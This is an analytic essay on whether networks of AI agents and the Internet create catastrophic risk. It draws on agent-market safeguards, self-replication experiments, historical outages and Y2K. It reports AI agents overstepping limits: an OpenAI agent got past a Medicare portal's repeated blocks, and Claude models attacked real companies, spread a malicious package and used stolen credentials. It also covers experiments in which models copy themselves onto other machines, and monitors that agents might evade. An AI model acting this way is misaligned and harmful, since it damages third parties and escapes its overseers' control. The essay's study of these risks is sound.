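- Market design: the market has guarded connections to the outside world and automatic brakes that slow or stop trading when activity surges. Every agent has an identity that leads back to a legal owner, and owners put down deposits that they lose if an agent misbehaves.
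- Baseline agent safety: each agent has to resist manipulation and stop on command, along with any work it has passed to others.
- Monitoring and oversight: people and programs watch the whole market for cascades, collusion and signs of general intelligence. They keep some alarm thresholds secret so that agents cannot stay just below them.
- Regulation: governments and insurers set standards, assign liability and prevent any group of agents from gaining too much power.

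Some of the measures are specific. An agent adding to a shared database would pay a higher fee for an entry that was 95 per cent redundant than for a new one, because near-copies make searches slower and less accurate for everybody else. A tiny tax on each message would discourage agents from flooding one another with offers. An automatic brake on any price that doubled within a week would have stopped the Amazon booksellers in about three days.

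The hardest problem is that the market is useful only if its agents can affect the real world, and every connection that lets them do so could also let harm spread beyond the market. Tomašev and colleagues want people to approve important actions, but they admit that agents might overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers. Careful agents may also be slower and more expensive, and so lose business to careless ones. Anyone who gained control of the market's central systems could switch off the safeguards or use them as weapons.

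The layers also have to fail independently. If each missed one dangerous event in ten and the misses were unrelated, only one in 10,000 would get past all four. If a shared weakness made every layer miss the same events, one in ten would get through. Tomašev and colleagues state this condition, but they also suggest using AI systems to judge agents' work and monitor their behaviour. A judge that ran on the same model as the agents might miss the same problems they do.

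Their first measure is to separate the market from the open Internet. This would protect people only from agents whose owners agreed, or were required, to keep them inside the market.

### Systems that no single company controls

Schneider is concerned with AI services outside any controlled market. These services might form megasystems, which could be too opaque for outsiders to understand and beyond the reach of the usual alignment methods. She calls this the AI Megasystem Control Problem.

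Most of those methods work on one model at a time. A developer trains the model on examples and ratings until it behaves as intended. Nobody can train a megasystem this way, because each company controls its own service and keeps the details secret from its rivals. Each could train its own part well and still miss behaviour that appears only when the parts interact.

Tomašev and colleagues are more hopeful, because they think interactions between agents may be easier to inspect than the inner workings of a single powerful model. An overseer can record and slow down messages and payments. This is an advantage where somebody runs the market, but it does little to solve Schneider's problem.

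Schneider also thinks concentrating on AGI is a mistake, because a savant system, one with uneven abilities, might even reach superintelligence without ever matching the ordinary range of human abilities. A group of agents that could run a fraud across a million bank accounts but failed at simple puzzles would not be a patchwork AGI, so an alarm set to detect general intelligence might miss it.

### A power grid run by agents

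Darius and colleagues, of the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, worked out in detail how interacting agents might endanger an electricity supply. In their scenario, homes with solar panels and batteries sell spare power. AI agents manage the homes, pool the output of many homes into "virtual power plants", help to run the national grid and trade across borders. Four kinds of trouble follow:

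1. Herding: good news about renewable energy prompts a few trading programs to buy. The price rises, so other programs buy too, and press reports of the rise attract still more buyers. The price loses touch with the cost of generating power, and eventually crashes.
2. Collusion: the agents learn to keep prices high without any agreement, as the petrol programs seem to have done.
3. Chaos: some agents follow trends, some bet against them, and others fake them to lure the followers. Prices swing in ways that nobody can predict.
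4. Private communication: the agents develop signals of their own that people cannot read. A fault or an attacker disrupts the signals, the agents stop coordinating, and local failures spread into a blackout. Engineers struggle to find the cause because they cannot tell what the agents were communicating.

Agents that choose how to communicate can be useful. Darius and colleagues cite research in which agents that sent messages only when necessary cut communication by up to 30 to 40 per cent while keeping voltage at least as stable. Such savings might tempt a grid operator, particularly where communication is expensive.

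The first three troubles directly affect prices, and only the fourth leads step by step to a blackout. The fourth depends on AI agents taking on work in the grid's control system, which human operators now run. A fault or an attack must also set it off, so the agents mainly make the grid more fragile and harder to repair. Operators could reduce this risk by requiring fixed messages that engineers can read, with some loss of efficiency. Darius and colleagues call their method exploratory, and the scenario provides little evidence of how likely any of this is.

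In their second scenario, the harm is slower. AI agents in a welfare system develop shared habits in how they treat people, and these habits become a social score that nobody designed but that affects people's chances in life. Darius and colleagues knew of no welfare system that used interacting agents, although several governments had already had trouble with simpler automated decisions.

### A future network and stronger single models

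Tomašev and colleagues say their proposals concern a large future network of agents, not the one that exists today. Part of their case for a patchwork was that no single model came close to having all the necessary skills. They noted that most models had a time horizon of under three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

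Single models have since improved a great deal. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That figure is for one of the strongest models, while Tomašev and colleagues' figure was for most models, so the two are not directly comparable. But the more one model can do alone, the less reason there is to expect general intelligence to appear first in a group.

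The best reply to this objection is that a company may still send routine work to cheap specialist models even if an expensive model could do all of it. Strong models can also work in groups, and Tomašev and colleagues intend their defences to apply to several AGIs dealing with one another. Better single models therefore weaken the prediction that a patchwork will come first much more than they weaken the worry about what agents do together, and they may even make collusion easier.

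The patchwork idea also has some internal tension. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to coordinate better than people do, partly because many may be copies of one model. Copies can have different tools, but they share the same underlying skills and faults. Agents from different developers are more likely to have complementary skills, but also to misunderstand one another, as the two driving models did.

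Another objection is that this danger comes from groups of machines and has little to do with the Internet. A thousand agents in one company's data centre could collude, or fail together, without any outside connection. But that company could at least test its agents together before using them. On the Internet, agents interact with others that their owners have never heard of, and often nobody is responsible for testing them together.

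## The view that the network only extends the reach of dangerous machines

Even a group of AI agents is made up of machines that people have set to work towards some aim. This points to a simpler account of the danger, in which the Internet by itself is fairly harmless. The argument for it has four steps:

1. People repair damage, so for harm to reach a global scale, something has to keep causing it despite their efforts.
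2. Something that pursues a goal can do this, because it tries another method when the first fails. Something without a goal cannot.
3. The Internet gives a program access to distant computers, room for copies, and speed, but it does not give it a goal.
4. A catastrophe that spreads through the Internet therefore needs a goal from somewhere else, and the danger lies with whatever has that goal.

The Slammer worm fits the second step quite well. Operators relieved the congestion by blocking the one kind of packet the worm sent, whereas an attacker who wanted to keep the network down would have switched to another kind. The goal could also come from a person, so the argument covers criminals and governments too, but on this view the network is only their tool.

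In the extreme case, which Bostrom (2014) described in *Superintelligence*, the machine itself resists correction. He expected that an unfriendly superintelligence, once it existed, would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences. An engineer correcting a wrong DNS record faces no such resistance from the record.

### Bostrom on an Internet that wakes up

Bostrom also considered whether the network could itself produce the goal-seeking mind. He counted networks and organisations as one of several possible paths to superintelligence. A group's intelligence, he wrote, depends on how able its members are, how much effort they need to communicate, and how much they waste on things like status games and concealing information. A better web could help with the last two. He thought such improvements might eventually produce a weak form of superintelligence, but would more probably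 just help people solve problems, including how to build intelligent machines.

He then turned to Vinge's idea that the Internet might one day "wake up". His reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. One could object that machine intelligence is hard enough to achieve by laborious engineering, so it is incredible that it would arise spontaneously.
2. The story does not have to rely on chance, however. Over many years, many people might improve the web's search programs, data formats and software agents, and the protocols through which those agents deal with one another.
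3. These improvements could add up to a system with vast computing power and everything else it needed for explosive growth, except for one ingredient. When somebody added that, the system might become superintelligent.
4. This scenario "converges into" another path, the building of artificial general intelligence.

The second step has held up well, since companies now publish protocols for this purpose. The fourth matters most to the view that the danger lies in machines. If people build the network's mind out of AI programs, it is an AI system spread over many computers, and anyone who worries about it should worry about AI.

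Bostrom did not conclude that the network poses no separate danger. He also wrote that the path to machine superintelligence could make a big difference to how much control people have over it. A company that builds an AGI in its own data centre can at least cut its power. If the same system grew up across computers belonging to ten thousand owners, no single owner could turn it off.

### What tests of self-copying measure

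If the danger comes from the machines, it should grow as the machines become more capable, even if the network stays the same. Researchers have come close to checking this by testing whether AI models can copy themselves to other computers.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, uses a set of 20 tests called RepliBench. The tests include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud company. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these tests. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

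AISI thought those models were still unlikely to copy themselves under real conditions. The tasks were simplified, and the models did better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on a new computer and staying there. The tests also cover each step separately. AISI reasons that a model that cannot do every step probably cannot copy itself, but one that can do each step alone might still fail to carry them all out in sequence.

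Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told an AI agent to break into a second computer and set up a working AI model there, including its weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model) and the software that lets it act as an agent. They gave the same task to three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI.

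| Model | Released | Refusals | Working copies in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 42 of 127 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 46 of 82 | 33% |

The target and the connection to it stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from the models. Most of the recent gain was in copying. Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in all 37 runs where it did not refuse, but produced a working copy in only six. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 and produced 29 working copies.

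Air and colleagues also started one small model, Qwen3.6-27B, on a computer in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and successive copies spread to machines in Finland and then India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

These results are less alarming than they sound. The targets were deliberately easy, with one weakness each and none of the defences a company would normally add. The agents did not have to find a machine to attack, and Air and colleagues thought finding suitable machines on the real Internet would probably be the main bottleneck. The Anthropic and OpenAI models copied a Qwen model because they had no access to their own weights. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's success rate falls from 33 per cent to 15.

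### Copies on cheap devices

Few computers on the Internet have the expensive processors that a large model needs. Two Anthropic researchers argued in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) that this might not protect people for long. They looked at cheap connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, got itself or another model running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware they tried.

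Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reported that the researchers had removed some security steps from these tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

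Such a program would spread slowly, taking days to double its number of copies. At two days per doubling, one copy would become 75,000 in about a month, while Slammer reached that number in about ten minutes. The slow spread would give people more time to respond, but it might also help the program escape notice, and there would be no central point at which to shut it off.

Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* notes that the experiments did not show an AI system spreading by itself across real household devices. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that AI could hijack the entire Internet within a year. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who found "more than a hint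 of vendor exaggeration" in the research. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said nobody yet knew how likely such spread was.

In the equation for worms, an outbreak spreads faster when the number of vulnerable machines, N, is larger, and both the program and the network can raise N. An ordinary worm can use only machines with a weakness that its author knew about, so a program that can work out unfamiliar devices has a larger N even if nobody connects a new one. N also rises when people connect more badly secured televisions, even if AI stops improving. A large N does no harm of this kind without a capable program, which supports the view. But a larger N can also double the speed of an outbreak, so the view understates the network's effect when it says that the network "only" extends the machines' reach.

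Copying also falls short of the evolution that Hendrycks feared. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, found that small language models can reproduce and evolve, and that selection improves them. But selection lowers their mutation rate, which can fall to zero in language models, unlike in living things. This may limit how far they evolve. Reproducing by teaching offspring is still too difficult and expensive for large models.

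None of these tests shows that a model would try to spread without being asked. Air and colleagues put the goal in the prompt. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI had no evidence of models attempting to copy themselves spontaneously. Air and colleagues, however, cite a 2025 experiment in which over half of the models tried to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of computers. By this argument, capability without a goal is no more dangerous than the network, so whether models would try to spread unprompted matters as much as their rising success rates.

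### The Medicare portal

In 2026, agents with ordinary tasks got into real systems. One of them entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent belonged to OpenAI, which was using it internally, without the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent turned to the Medicare portal, where it retrieved both public and non-public data.

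The harm was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported OpenAI's statement that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had accessed patient records. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggested that the incident could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

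The delay in reporting the breach is more worrying. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, but the company did not notify the Australian government until 10 September, almost 12 weeks after the event. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, then took another day and a half to notice the email.

The network let the agent reach a portal it should not have been using, but the persistence came from the agent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal repeatedly blocked the agent, which "found a way around those blocks". A simple program that downloads statistics would have recorded an error and stopped.

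### Anthropic's three incidents

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its models gained access to the systems of three real organisations, which it did not name. The models' task was to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told them that they had no Internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the tests.

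- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised in every run that the system was real, but carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to go further into that company's infrastructure.
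- An experimental model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the company was real and stopped.

Anthropic found no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a flaw in the models' training. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it also criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had detected the intrusion.

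The same actions would have harmed nobody in the sealed environment that Anthropic thought it had. The models could not have done this damage without the network, so the answer to the isolation test is no. But the experimental model also had an open connection, and it stopped. This suggests that safer models would have prevented at least some of the harm, as the view predicts.

The package fits the view less well. Mythos 5 had no information that the security company existed. The company's scanner installed the package during its routine checks of packages from the registry. The model supplied the malicious code and the aim, but two other automated systems, working normally, determined the victim.

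### Failures in which nothing pursues a goal

The argument works well against the idea of a network mind. If Bostrom is right, people would build a global brain in much the same way as any other AI. But the argument doesn't apply to the ARPANET collapse or the Amazon outage, because nothing in either system pursued a goal.

People who hold the view can reply that such failures fall short of global catastrophe. The ARPANET and Amazon failures were largely over within a day, and engineers could fix each fault once they understood it because nothing was trying to stop them.

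The four steps are not enough to support this reply. Repair can be slow even when no one opposes it, as it was when the ARPANET failed and its engineers could reach most of the machines only through the failed network. The second step is also false as stated. The 1918 influenza virus had no goals, yet it killed tens of millions of people despite efforts to stop it.

A defender could answer that a virus copies itself and changes, so it behaves much as if it had a goal, while an outage does neither. The distinction is reasonable, but it implies that self-copying programs without goals might also cause a catastrophe, which would make worms a separate danger.

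For outages, the reply depends on the first step, that people repair damage. They do, but they have to do it before food or medicine runs out. A failure can be large without any goal behind it, and whether people can repair it in time depends on how much has stopped and how long they can cope without it.

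## The view that growth has been managed and failures repaired

So far, people have repaired the Internet's failures before food or medicine ran out. Those who doubt that the Internet is a separate danger think this is more than luck. They point out that the network's growth has caused alarm since the 1980s, and that engineers and users have coped each time, even when the alarm was justified.

### The congestion collapse of 1986

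In October 1986, the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. A page of text that had taken half a second now took nearly seven minutes. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, called this the first of a series of "congestion collapses". Ordinary computers were causing them by the way they handled delay:

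1. A computer sends a packet and waits for the receiver to acknowledge it. If no acknowledgement arrives within a set time, the sender assumes that the network has lost the packet and sends it again.
2. When the network is busy, packets queue at the gateways, as engineers then called routers. Many acknowledgements then arrive after the time limit, so senders repeat packets that are only late.
3. The repeats lengthen the queues, which makes more packets late. Gateways with no room left drop packets, and senders have to repeat those too.

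The standard rule was to wait twice the average round-trip time. Jacobson calculated that this could work only at up to 30 per cent of the network's capacity, because delays become more variable as well as longer as a network fills. At 75 per cent, he expected round-trip times to vary by a factor of sixteen.

He described the feedback with a short equation:

L(i) = N + γL(i−1)

L(i) is the average queue in one short interval, N is the part that comes from new traffic, and γ (gamma) measures how much of the previous interval's queue carries over, including the repeats it causes. If N is 10 and γ is 0.5, the queue levels off at 20. If γ is 1.2, a queue of 10 grows to 22, then 36, then 54, even though new traffic stays the same.

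Jacobson and his colleague Mike Karels changed the rules for sending. A computer now began with one packet in transit and doubled the number each round trip. If an acknowledgement failed to arrive in time, the computer recorded half the current number as a safe level and began again from one. For example, a computer that missed an acknowledgement with 16 packets in transit would go back to 1, double to 2, 4 and 8, and then increase by one each round trip to 9, 10 and 11. The new rules also based the time a computer waited for an acknowledgement on how much delays varied, and lengthened it after each failure. The doubling and the halving took about three lines of code each.

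In one test, four computers each sent a megabyte over a shared line. Under the old rules, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets were repeats, and the slowest connection ran at a sixteenth of the speed of the fastest. Under the new rules, only 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and useful data filled the line.

Jacobson and Karels put the code for this repair into Berkeley Unix, an operating system, and each computer that ran it sent data more slowly when its own packets went missing. Engineers had directed the 1980 ARPANET repair from a control centre, but this one needed no central direction and no changes to the gateways. According to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*, the solution is still in use. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* describes later refinements, including a 1994 version that treats growing delay as an early warning,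 so that senders can slow down before the network drops packets.

The collapse needed no autonomous machine, so it passes the absence test. It also comes close to being a danger produced by growth alone. In a version of the paper from November 1988, Jacobson and Karels linked the congestion to the "explosive growth" of computer networks, though they traced much of it to badly written sending programs. The sceptics can therefore use this case to argue that engineers can repair a separate danger from the network, but not to deny that such a danger can exist.

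The repair was also incomplete. Jacobson admitted that senders could keep the total traffic within the network's capacity but could not guarantee fair shares. He wanted gateways to drop most of the packets from computers that took more than their share.

### Metcalfe's prediction

Nine years later, in December 1995, Robert Metcalfe predicted in the magazine InfoWorld that the Internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996. Metcalfe had invented Ethernet, a standard way to connect nearby computers. Elon University's archive of Internet predictions records that he gave 11 reasons, including that flat-rate pricing could not pay for the capacity that further growth would need.

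In *Eating My Collapse Column*, Metcalfe (1997) admitted that he had been wrong to predict that the Internet would collapse in 1996. He had just eaten the column in front of about 1,000 people. He judged the prediction by whether 1996 had brought a "gigalapse", a single outage in which users lost a billion hours. In the biggest outage that year, at the online service AOL, they lost 118 million hours. He added that "we were lucky" and that he stood by his story, because Internet providers still needed to cooperate more. In a mailing-list exchange with Beckman (2022), the network engineer Fred Baker recalled that Metcalfe renewed the prediction in 1998 but declined an invitation to speak about it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops Internet standards.

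Robert Metcalfe had predicted a gigalapse, an outage totaling one billion lost user-hours. The worst outage was less than an eighth of that size, so luck is a weak explanation for why his prediction failed. But a much shorter outage could now cause a gigalapse. In 1995, all 50 million users would have had to lose the network for 20 hours. With today's 6.3 billion users, it would take less than ten minutes.

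### The year 2000

Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, pointed out that this flaw differed from ordinary software errors because it could make many systems fail at once. Little went wrong in the end. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax, here comes a history lesson* puts the cost of preparation at around US$300 billion. People still disagree about whether that money averted a disaster or was largely wasted.

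Thomas, who had led this work for the consultants Deloitte & Touche, believed the danger was real and cited tests in which equipment failed. When Chrysler set the clocks at an assembly plant forward to the last day of 1999, the security system would not let anybody in or out. Kraft, the food company, tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates. About three of those 83, or 4 per cent, would have gone wrong. Either side can use Kraft's result, because fewer than one controller in 250 was faulty, but Kraft said a fault in any of them would force it to stop the process concerned.

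The economist John Quiggin doubted the Y2K danger before 2000 arrived. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) argues that the work prevented some fairly minor problems but that most of the money was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and the country worked only on critical systems, yet it had no serious trouble. Quiggin thought most organisations should have waited for systems to fail and then fixed them, except for the few that had to run without interruption. One consulting firm had expected 35 per cent of the failures to occur during 1999. When that year passed with no reports of a critical system failing, he saw little reason to expect any in 2000.

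Defenders of the spending had several replies. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that developing countries depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it broke. Quiggin accepted that this might be true of very poor countries but thought it absurd to say of Italy. Others suggested that Italy had benefited from American research into the problem. Quiggin replied that Australia could have done the same and saved its money. The senator who led the American inquiry said in Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* that many people abroad had been too embarrassed to report their failures. Embarrassment could explain why small faults went unreported, but a country could hardly hide the loss of its electricity.

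Quiggin also argued that leap years had tested programmers' handling of dates many times without publicized problems. Thomas gave a counterexample in which the control system at an aluminium plant could not handle the 366th day of 1996, so it shut down and damaged equipment. Staff at a sister plant with the same software heard about the failure in time to override theirs.

Both accounts are probably partly right. Repairs to critical systems may well have prevented some serious failures, but much of the checking elsewhere achieved little. *Why The Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (2017) adds that some organisations avoided trouble by switching to manual operation, and that fewer of the computers built into other equipment were vulnerable than people had feared.

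The two explanations have different implications for the sceptics. If the Y2K danger was small, forecasters of digital disaster were wrong again. If it was large and people removed it, they had years of warning, a known cause and an exact deadline. The UN-backed International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) called the experience "uniquely successful", a description that gives little reason to expect the same success next time.

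### Cerf's reply to Hillis

When Hillis called for a backup network at the 2013 TED conference, the organisers asked Vint Cerf to respond from the stage. In *Actually, the Internet's going to be just fine*, Cerf told the story of Metcalfe's column and said the Internet had grown at least a millionfold since 1983. He did not think further growth meant collapse. Engineers were still making the network more resilient, and he expected it to become harder to shut down as it spread.

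Cerf conceded that people should think about the possibility, and he was open to a backup if Hillis had a specific idea. He also thought it prudent to ask how engineers would design the network if they started again, with better security among other things, and then to add what they could to the existing one.

Cerf's point about spread applies to the network as a whole, but a hospital that cannot reach its patients' records is not helped by most of the world still being online. His later warning in The Independent about the network's fragility fits such a case better than his optimism at TED does.

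### Odlyzko's case for muddling through

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, went further than Cerf and argued that people can live well with an insecure network. In *Providing Security With Insecure Systems*, Odlyzko (2010) asked why none of the giant disasters experts had long warned of had happened. He answered that computers are part of a wider world of laws, institutions and personal relationships. A thief with a stolen password may still have to launder the money, which usually takes accomplices, and the more people are involved, the more mistakes they make.

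He gave the example of faxed signatures, which businesses relied on even though they are easy to forge, while specialists worked on secure digital signatures. A single forgery seldom did serious harm, because the same deal usually also involved meetings, phone calls and bank transfers. Similarly, all the electronic voting machines in use had turned out to be suspect, so officials were adding paper records that they could check afterwards. In both cases, people limited the damage by keeping an older, slower method alongside the new one.

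Fabius Maximus' *Why hackers haven’t destroyed America* (2019) quotes at length from a later essay in which Odlyzko concluded that cybersecurity was "not very important". He wrote that simple tools for improving it had existed for decades, and that nothing terrible had happened when people did not use them. He doubted that any digital disaster had hurt a large population nearly as much as Hurricane Maria hurt Puerto Rico in 2017.

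Odlyzko also observed that most of the prominent computer disasters had come from bugs and operators' mistakes. This weakens his argument as a reply to Hillis, because police work, deterrence and the incompetence of criminals limit what attackers can do but do not stop a cascade like Amazon's, which had no attacker. Manual methods and backups would help with both attacks and accidental failures.

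He told Communications of the ACM that there would surely be a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" and that governments should concentrate on recovering quickly from any large failure, whatever its cause. He thought engineers could prove that small backup systems would work correctly, though they could not do so for today's giant operating systems. His view is quite close to that of Hillis, who also wanted a simple system to fall back on.

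### Criticism of "cyber doom"

Forecasts that a digital attack or failure will bring down a whole society are sometimes called "cyber doom". Scholars have criticised them partly for their effect on policy. Veale and Brown (2020), in *Cybersecurity*, noted a concern that cybersecurity's strong association with defence agencies leads governments to wrongly treat their programmes as matters of national security.

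Quiggin's account of the year 2000 suggests why such forecasts are popular. Officials who advised waiting would get little credit if they were right and a lot of blame if they were wrong. Those who recommended checking everything ran almost no risk, because they could say that a quiet New Year proved the checking had worked. These incentives are a good reason to distrust a forecaster's confidence, but the forecast could still be right.

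The security specialist Geer, in *A Rubicon*, took the opposite position, that cybersecurity and the future of humanity are "now conjoined". He stated this as an axiom, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who agrees with Odlyzko.

### Survival as evidence

The sceptics' case relies on a long record without a catastrophe, which is good evidence against a high annual risk but weaker evidence against a lower one. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe had been the same in each of the 43 years since 1983. At 7 per cent a year, the chance of getting this far without one would have been only about 4 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, it would have been 42 per cent, yet that same annual risk would mean a 64 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe over the next 50 years.

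The early years should also count for less as evidence of safety. The Internet had 10,000 users in 1986, according to ESnet, and even a permanent collapse then could not have been a global catastrophe. Half of humanity has been online only since about 2019. Even if the risk of catastrophe were 10 per cent a year, there would be a 48 per cent chance of getting through the seven years since then without one.

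Sceptics can reply that the record also contains many smaller failures, and that people's success in repairing them counts as evidence too. But the repair of the 1986 failure depended on a small community. Jacobson described his method at an IETF meeting in February 1987, and a month later a fellow engineer suggested a better name for part of it on the group's mailing list. Jacobson copied another part from a colleague after hearing him speak. A similar change now would have to reach billions of devices from competing manufacturers, and security fixes often spread slowly.

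Dependence has also grown, which is one reason to take seriously Thomas's claim that the risk of catastrophic failure was much higher in 2017 than in 1999. Odlyzko argues that protection grows with dependence. He expected crime to move online as the economy did, and spending on security to follow at a measured pace. The interviewer from Communications of the ACM pointed out that operating systems had grown from under 50,000 lines of code to nearly 100 million and become far more reliable. Odlyzko credited the improvement to accumulated patches, more thorough testing, and programs that monitor other programs. He gave no figures on whether defences as a whole were keeping pace with dependence.

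Recent evidence is mixed. The security writer Bruce Schneier notes that AI systems are getting better at both finding and patching software flaws, which could help attackers or defenders. He is optimistic but calls his view speculation. Anthropic's incidents in 2026 were less encouraging, since the victims the company contacted had not noticed the intrusions. AI agents may also weaken a protection Odlyzko relied on, because an attacker with hundreds of agents needs fewer human accomplices.

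His other main protection, the older way of working, lasts only as long as people maintain it. A business that still has paper forms and staff who know how to use them can keep going through an outage, but both cost money and seem wasteful when there is no outage.

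## How much harm a failure of the network could do

Both sides accept that every network failure so far has fallen well short of a global catastrophe. They disagree about whether a failure with no goal behind it could ever become one. The answer depends on how much damage the largest failures have done and on what could make a future one last longer or spread more widely.

### Four large failures

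In June 2017, attackers hid the NotPetya worm in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The worm scrambled the contents of the computers it reached and displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not bring the files back. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. Many of the victims had little to do with the conflict in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in Wired that the only surviving copy of Maersk's central login records was on a machine in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline before the worm could reach it.

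The next failure was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows crash, then crash again at each restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but millions of machines had already installed it, and many of them needed someone at the keyboard to delete one file.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, failed on 18 November 2025. A change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that helps Cloudflare tell people from bots, which pushed the file over a fixed limit and crashed the program that read it. For a while the database alternated between producing good and bad versions of the file, so the service kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers suspected an attack. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes a different Cloudflare failure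 three months later, in which a clean-up program treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' addresses from the Internet.

Haranas put Microsoft's outage of 12 November first on the list for 2026. The outage closely resembled the four-server cascade described earlier. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the gateway servers that connect people to their email had a defect that made them stop responding under heavy load. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) adds that the defect had been there for more than three months. Microsoft's load tests had missed it because they used older machines with fewer processor cores.

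On the day, about 14 per cent of capacity was offline for maintenance, so the remaining servers carried about 16 per cent more than usual. An automatic system had also moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting and messaging service, onto the same gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft considered this combination normal. But as servers stopped responding, the system passed their traffic to others, until more than 80 per cent of the servers in North America had stopped responding. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that a separate mechanism for containing such failures also failed, so the trouble spread worldwide. Engineers then had to take each server out of service, restart it, patch it, restart it again and put it back.

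| Failure | Scale | Duration | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | 45,000 PCs at Maersk alone | Ten days to reinstall them | Over $10 billion (White House) |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million Windows machines | Six days until 97% were working | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies (Parametrix, an insurance firm) |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Sites using its network | Just under six hours | No agreed figure |
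| Microsoft, 2026 | A service with about 430 million users | 23 hours 50 minutes | About $7 billion (Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy) |

All four pass the absence test. NotPetya followed fixed instructions, and Microsoft ruled out AI tools as well as an attack.

### What the estimates leave out

The loss figures are rough. The White House never published a method for its NotPetya estimate, and Parametrix counted only Fortune 500 companies, leaving out Microsoft. The 430 million in the table is the total number of people who use Microsoft 365, some of whom were not using it at the time.

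Insured losses are smaller and just as uncertain. For CrowdStrike, Asharq Al-Awsat's *عطل «مايكروسوفت» يكلّف شركات التأمين ما يصل إلى 500 مليون دولار* gives $400 million to $1.5 billion. *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) collects several estimates for the Microsoft outage. CyberCube, which models such risks for insurers, expected less than $100 million, with $350 million as a cautious upper limit. The credit-rating agency Morningstar DBRS estimated $300 million to $500 million. Howard credits the highest estimate, $700 million, to the broker Acrisure, but Báo Mới's *Sự cố Microsoft 365* credits it to Kovrr, another risk-modelling firm.

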